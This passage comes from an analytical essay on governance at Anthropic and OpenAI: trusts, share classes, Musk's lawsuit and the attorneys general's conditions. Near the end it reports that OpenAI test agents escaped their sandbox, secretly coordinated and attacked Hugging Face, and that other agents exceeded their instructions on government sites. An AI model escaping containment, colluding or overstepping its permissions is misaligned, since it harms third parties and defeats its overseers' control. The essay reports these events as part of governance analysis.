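Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and added an outside check to its PBC status. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's lawyers and published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that a group of trustees with expertise in areas such as AI and ethics would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the directors. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, quotes the company's announcement of 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board.

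Anthropic then sold shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that it had completed the offering by 20 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, sets out who votes on what:

| Shares | Main holders | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on other matters, including the remaining directors |
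| Class A | Public investors and the co-founders | The other 49.9 per cent |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the trust's share has no expiry date. In late October, four of the five trustee seats were filled, one of them by Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

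No bidder can gain control of this company by buying its public shares, so the takeover that Hart and Zingales described is impossible. Their preferred remedy is also impossible, because public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. The company's purpose depends on the values of its trustees and founders, which is the weakness Zingales saw in public benefit corporations. Here, however, a founder whose values change does not control most of the board.

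The trust meets only half of Tallarita's condition. It gives outsiders power but no financial incentive to use it well, because the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The stock market listing brings the kind of disclosure he wanted. It is also unclear who would act if the trustees neglected their job. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the company can sue them, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. But as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out, shareholders are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something unsafe but profitable.

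Investors may also be able to abolish the trust. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who found that a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They were describing the rules before the share offering changed the distribution of votes.

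Fried considers this power an advantage, because guardians whom nobody can remove may defeat their own purpose. Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the Israeli company permanent rights. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman is still in charge and many of the researchers most concerned about safety have left.

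Fried may be right that trustees will be more careful if investors can remove them, but the purpose would then bind the company only as far as investors will tolerate. Anthropic's trust has also never faced a revolt by staff or suppliers. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares without votes, but that may not stop them from putting pressure on the trust, since Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either.

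### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk withdrew the state suit that Zingales had defended and filed a new one in federal court in August 2024. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, excluded his claim of breach of fiduciary duty in May 2025 but let other claims go to trial. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, as OPB reported.

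The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026). OpenAI had argued that Musk's donations came without conditions and that it had to restructure to compete. Musk said afterwards that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune reported that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. By early December 2026, no news had emerged of a filing or ruling in that appeal.

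Zingales had made no prediction about the result, and his policy reasons do not depend on it. But the case shows a practical difficulty that is missing from his example. A building for orphans becomes a child-care centre on a particular day, so the donor knows when to sue. OpenAI changed over several years, through the capped-profit company of 2019, Microsoft's investments and the secrecy about GPT-4. A donor who sues early will hear that the purpose is still intact, and one who waits until the change is obvious may be too late.

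Musk was also an unusual donor because he owned a competing AI company and, as Tallarita notes, had thought OpenAI should be partly for-profit. A donor with cleaner motives might have had a stronger case, but few such donors could afford years of litigation against a company of OpenAI's size.

Zingales wondered whether Musk's suit was only a stunt to make California's attorney general act, since he believed nobody else could bring such a case. The case reached a jury, but the attorney general declined to join it.

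## Why investors wanted nonprofit control removed, and who could stop it

When Zingales discussed OpenAI with Rose Chan Loui in April 2025, the company planned to end nonprofit control. It would move its business into a public benefit corporation, the form whose weakness he had described a year earlier. The charity would become what Chan Loui called a typical corporate foundation and make grants for health, education and science. McLean asked what the new corporation's public purpose would mean in practice, and Chan Loui answered, "It's good PR." OpenAI's latest funding round had valued it at $300 billion and set a year-end deadline for the change.

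### What the investors' demand implies

In the Capitalisn't episode, Zingales asked why investors needed control when the earliest could already make 100 times their money. OpenAI maintained that it could not raise more money unless new investors gained control. Zingales argued that the charity's board has no reason to block a decision that makes money and does no harm, so investors lose only when it stops something very profitable but bad for humanity. If they insist on removing the board's control, he reasoned, they must expect such decisions to arise, and those are "exactly the points where you don't want them to get control".

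Chan Loui agreed. Former employees had told her that OpenAI was skipping safety protocols in its race to build AGI. She added that anyone who objects to capping returns at 100 times their investment must expect to make far more than a trillion dollars.

The inference works only if the board never makes mistakes, a condition neither of them discussed. A board can block harmless decisions as well as harmful ones, or act so abruptly that it damages the company without preventing any harm. After November 2023, investors had good reason to fear this. Suppose they estimated a 2 per cent chance each year of another sudden firing that destroyed the company. At a valuation of $300 billion, the expected loss would be $6 billion a year, even if OpenAI never had an opportunity to profit from harming anyone.

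The episode also did not consider lower caps or rivals' simpler terms. Later investors probably had caps well below 100 times their investment, so someone who invested in 2025 might have reached the limit much sooner. That would be a reason to remove the cap, but the charity could have kept control without one. Rivals' simpler terms are a better explanation, because investors who can buy ordinary shares elsewhere will want a discount on shares in a company that puts its mission ahead of their returns. However, investors evidently tolerate some outside control, since Anthropic was raising billions at the time while its trust was gaining the power to choose most of its directors.

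OpenAI's managers also had their own reasons to want the charity's control removed, because its board had fired their chief executive. They were the ones who said that investors would not put in money without control. Zingales's argument therefore shows that somebody expected nonprofit control to be expensive, but not how much of the expense would come from giving up harmful profits.

### Safe AI or fast AI

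Zingales also considered the best argument for speed, which is that if AGI will cure all diseases, as Altman's predictions suggest, reaching it a month earlier could save millions of lives. He replied that the charity's mission was "to develop safe AI, not to benefit humankind in the largest possible way". He therefore thought events had vindicated Toner, because OpenAI had responded to her warnings by going faster.

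The best-known version of the mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, supports him less than he suggested. It does not mention safety, and anyone who believes in the cures can argue that delay harms humanity. Chan Loui had better evidence in OpenAI's rewriting of the charity's legal purpose around 2020, soon after it created the capped-profit company. The old version was about raising money for AI research, and the new one was about ensuring that AI is developed "safely and for the benefit of humanity". Someone she asked said the change was deliberate, because people had taken risks in some earlier incidents. Under this wording, the directors cannot justify unsafe development by saying it is faster, though they still have to decide how much safety is enough.

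Zingales expected OpenAI to argue also that it had to reach AGI before China. He would have kept the charter even if that danger were real, because it refers to humanity and "the Chinese were part of humanity, too". This is a good answer to anyone who simply wants the United States to win, but a weaker one to someone who fears that a Chinese developer would be more careless, since an accident would hurt people in China as well. McLean doubted that coming first mattered much, since a follower such as DeepSeek might be able to copy the leader almost at once.

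### If OpenAI has lost its lead

McLean offered a more generous account of OpenAI's motives. Its founders had believed they were far enough ahead to control what was coming, but they had since lost that lead, and the company's $300 billion valuation could fall to zero. If OpenAI closed for humanity's sake, others would carry on and its disappearance would be "a blip". Becoming a for-profit company might at least let it keep some influence over how AI developed.

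Zingales replied that the charter already covers this case. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. He also said that a charity should not care if its valuation falls, because it is not after the money. Chan Loui suggested that a truly independent charity could support whichever developer it trusted most, and gave Anthropic as an example.

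If the leading developer is reckless, the charter's promise does not help, and McLean's argument for staying in the race is much stronger. Her objection also fits what Zingales had conceded about competition two months earlier.

By this time Zingales was also worried about the law. He called OpenAI a test of whether a serious nonprofit sector is possible "where a lot is at stake". Nonprofits, which include most universities and many hospitals, make up about 4 per cent of the American economy. McLean thought the case was too unusual to set a precedent, since a charity finds itself with hundreds of billions of dollars perhaps one time in a million. Zingales disagreed, saying that if OpenAI could ignore its purpose completely, all corporate charters would be "just pieces of paper". He thought a judge should do what is just, regardless of convenience.

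McLean is probably right that few charities will ever face such a temptation. But donors most need a charity's purpose to be binding when somebody stands to gain by abandoning it, so they can learn more from this case than from thousands of charities that nobody wants to take over.

### Directors with little to lose

McLean had called OpenAI's old board "toothless", and Zingales had a similar complaint about the law that is supposed to discipline directors. He asked Chan Loui what would happen to him if he sat on the charity's board and violated his duty to humanity, and concluded from her answer that the consequence would be "basically nothing". She said the attorney general could remove him and probably choose his replacement. Someone could also sue, but by then it might be very hard to undo what the company had done. A court might impose penalties, but directors usually have insurance,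 which she thought would cover them unless they were totally negligent.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had authority over OpenAI, Delaware's because OpenAI was incorporated there and California's because almost all the charity's assets were there. Delaware usually leaves companies alone, but its attorney general had told the court in Musk's case that the office was investigating the restructuring. California had asked OpenAI for documents but stayed out of Musk's suit. Chan Loui thought the state might be afraid of losing a $300 billion company. Zingales had noticed that many of OpenAI's proposed charitable projects were in California, and suspected the company was trying to win over the state's attorney general, who is elected.

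Zingales wanted the attorney general to dismiss the directors, make them personally pay a penalty and the legal costs, and appoint "serious people" to oversee the risks of AI within the existing structure. The threat of paying personally would certainly get directors' attention, but it could also discourage good candidates, and the penalties might punish the wrong people. The directors who fired Altman believed they were serving the mission, but an attorney general who thought them reckless could have made them pay. He did not say how the new directors would survive a staff revolt.

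Zingales also asked whether early employees could sue. According to Chan Loui, Greg Brockman once offered jobs to ten AI researchers at salaries far below what Google and Microsoft paid, and nine accepted because they cared about how AI would be developed. Zingales considered the pay they gave up a kind of donation, made on the understanding that OpenAI would keep to its purpose, and thought this gave them a clearer claim than Musk's.

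Chan Loui was less sure that they had standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. She mentioned a rarely used alternative, special-interest standing, under which a court could let employees or a foundation act for the public if the attorneys general lacked the resources or political will. Employees may be reluctant to use it, since OpenAI later gave its staff shares, and those with shares could gain from the change they would be suing to stop.

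### Musk's bid as a minimum price

If the charity gave up control, it was entitled to a fair price, but Chan Loui did not know how anyone could calculate one. The charity had provided the company's first $140 million, its employees and its original technology, while investors were entitled to profits before the charity was. Leaving investors' rights aside, Zingales said the charity should receive everything OpenAI was worth before any new investment, and at least a fraction of the value that new investment added. He admitted that the value before new investment was hard to estimate, because a company in this market has to keep developing.

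In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets the charity controlled. Zingales called this a stroke of genius because it set a minimum price. If the directors accepted less from OpenAI's own investors, they would have to explain why they had turned down more. They could say Musk was not serious or his ownership would be bad for humanity, but he had promised a board that would maintain the charity's purpose. The directors rejected the offer.

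Musk's bid was weaker evidence of a minimum price than Zingales suggested. Musk owned a competitor and was already suing OpenAI, so making the restructuring more expensive helped him even if he never bought anything. He was also bidding for control, which usually costs more than a minority stake.

In the end the charity kept control and received a stake worth more than Musk's bid. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the stake at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. Much of the difference comes from the rise in OpenAI's valuation after the bid. Musk's offer equalled about a third of the $300 billion valuation of April 2025, whereas the charity's shares came to about 26 per cent of the company.

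### What the attorneys general won

Zingales said in the episode, the text of which appeared on 21 April, that the charter, the attorney general, the lawsuit and fiduciary duty "all crumble in front of billions of dollars". On 5 May, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control. When the restructuring was completed in October 2025, investors' returns were no longer capped, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the new public benefit corporation, slightly more than the charity did.

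Investors therefore accepted nonprofit control once they could earn unlimited returns, which suggests that the cap on returns had mattered more to them than Zingales thought. They may also have expected the new form of control to cost them little.

The attorneys general had attached conditions to their approval. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers from two advocacy groups, counts 20 concessions and assessed in September 2026 how well OpenAI was keeping them. Oliver Hart had signed an earlier open letter from the campaign. Its findings on six of the main concessions were:

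| Concession | Finding in September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| The charity alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Kept |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Possibly broken |
| The charity's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, including a halt to a release | Kept |
| The company gives the charity the staff and resources it needs | Possibly broken |
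| Within a year, a second director sits only on the charity's board | Not yet met |
| The company reports publicly each year on its progress towards the mission | No report yet |

The rule about considering only the mission goes further than ordinary PBC law. Directors who cut a safety test short can no longer justify that by citing shareholders' profits, though they could still say that the revenue will pay for safety research. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as matters of safety and security.

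The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Musk's suit that the committee had formally requested delays to model releases twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not pushed back. Delaying a release is a much smaller step than firing a chief executive and gives the staff little reason to resign, so the committee can probably do it without provoking another revolt. But the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays.

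The charity's independence is more doubtful. OpenAI met the requirement for a second separate director on 9 September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. But nine of the charity's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, so most of the people who are supposed to check the company are also responsible for running it. Not For Private Gain adds that the safety committee's members are part-time, and that there is no public evidence of any staff dedicated to helping the charity oversee the company.

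### The hack and the pauses of 2026

The new arrangement faced its most serious challenge in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 AI agents meant to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

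Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about these warnings. The company has said the committee will oversee its investigation. The power to halt a release could not have prevented this attack, because the models did the damage during testing.

Then, in August, OpenAI announced a training pause that Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as the company's first in response to safety concerns. OpenAI had found that an unreleased model, Astra, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its internal policy required a pause at that level.

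A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that news of the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. That month the company also decided not to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

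The charity's board is not known to have played a part in any of these three decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy behind the August pause, the company's leaders approve or reject recommendations on safeguards, and the board's safety committee oversees their decisions. The pauses and the cancelled release are evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept delay for safety, which one would not expect from Zingales's verdict. They are much weaker evidence for nonprofit control, since the managers may have acted on their own judgement or under outside pressure. Condon notes that lawmakers and technology experts were urging AI companies to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for this.

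OpenAI can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safety committee could give that order, because OpenAI had not published the committee's contractual rights by September.

OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which may test the charity's powers again. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the charity will still appoint the directors afterwards and that the committee will keep its rights. The charity must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken its own voting rights.
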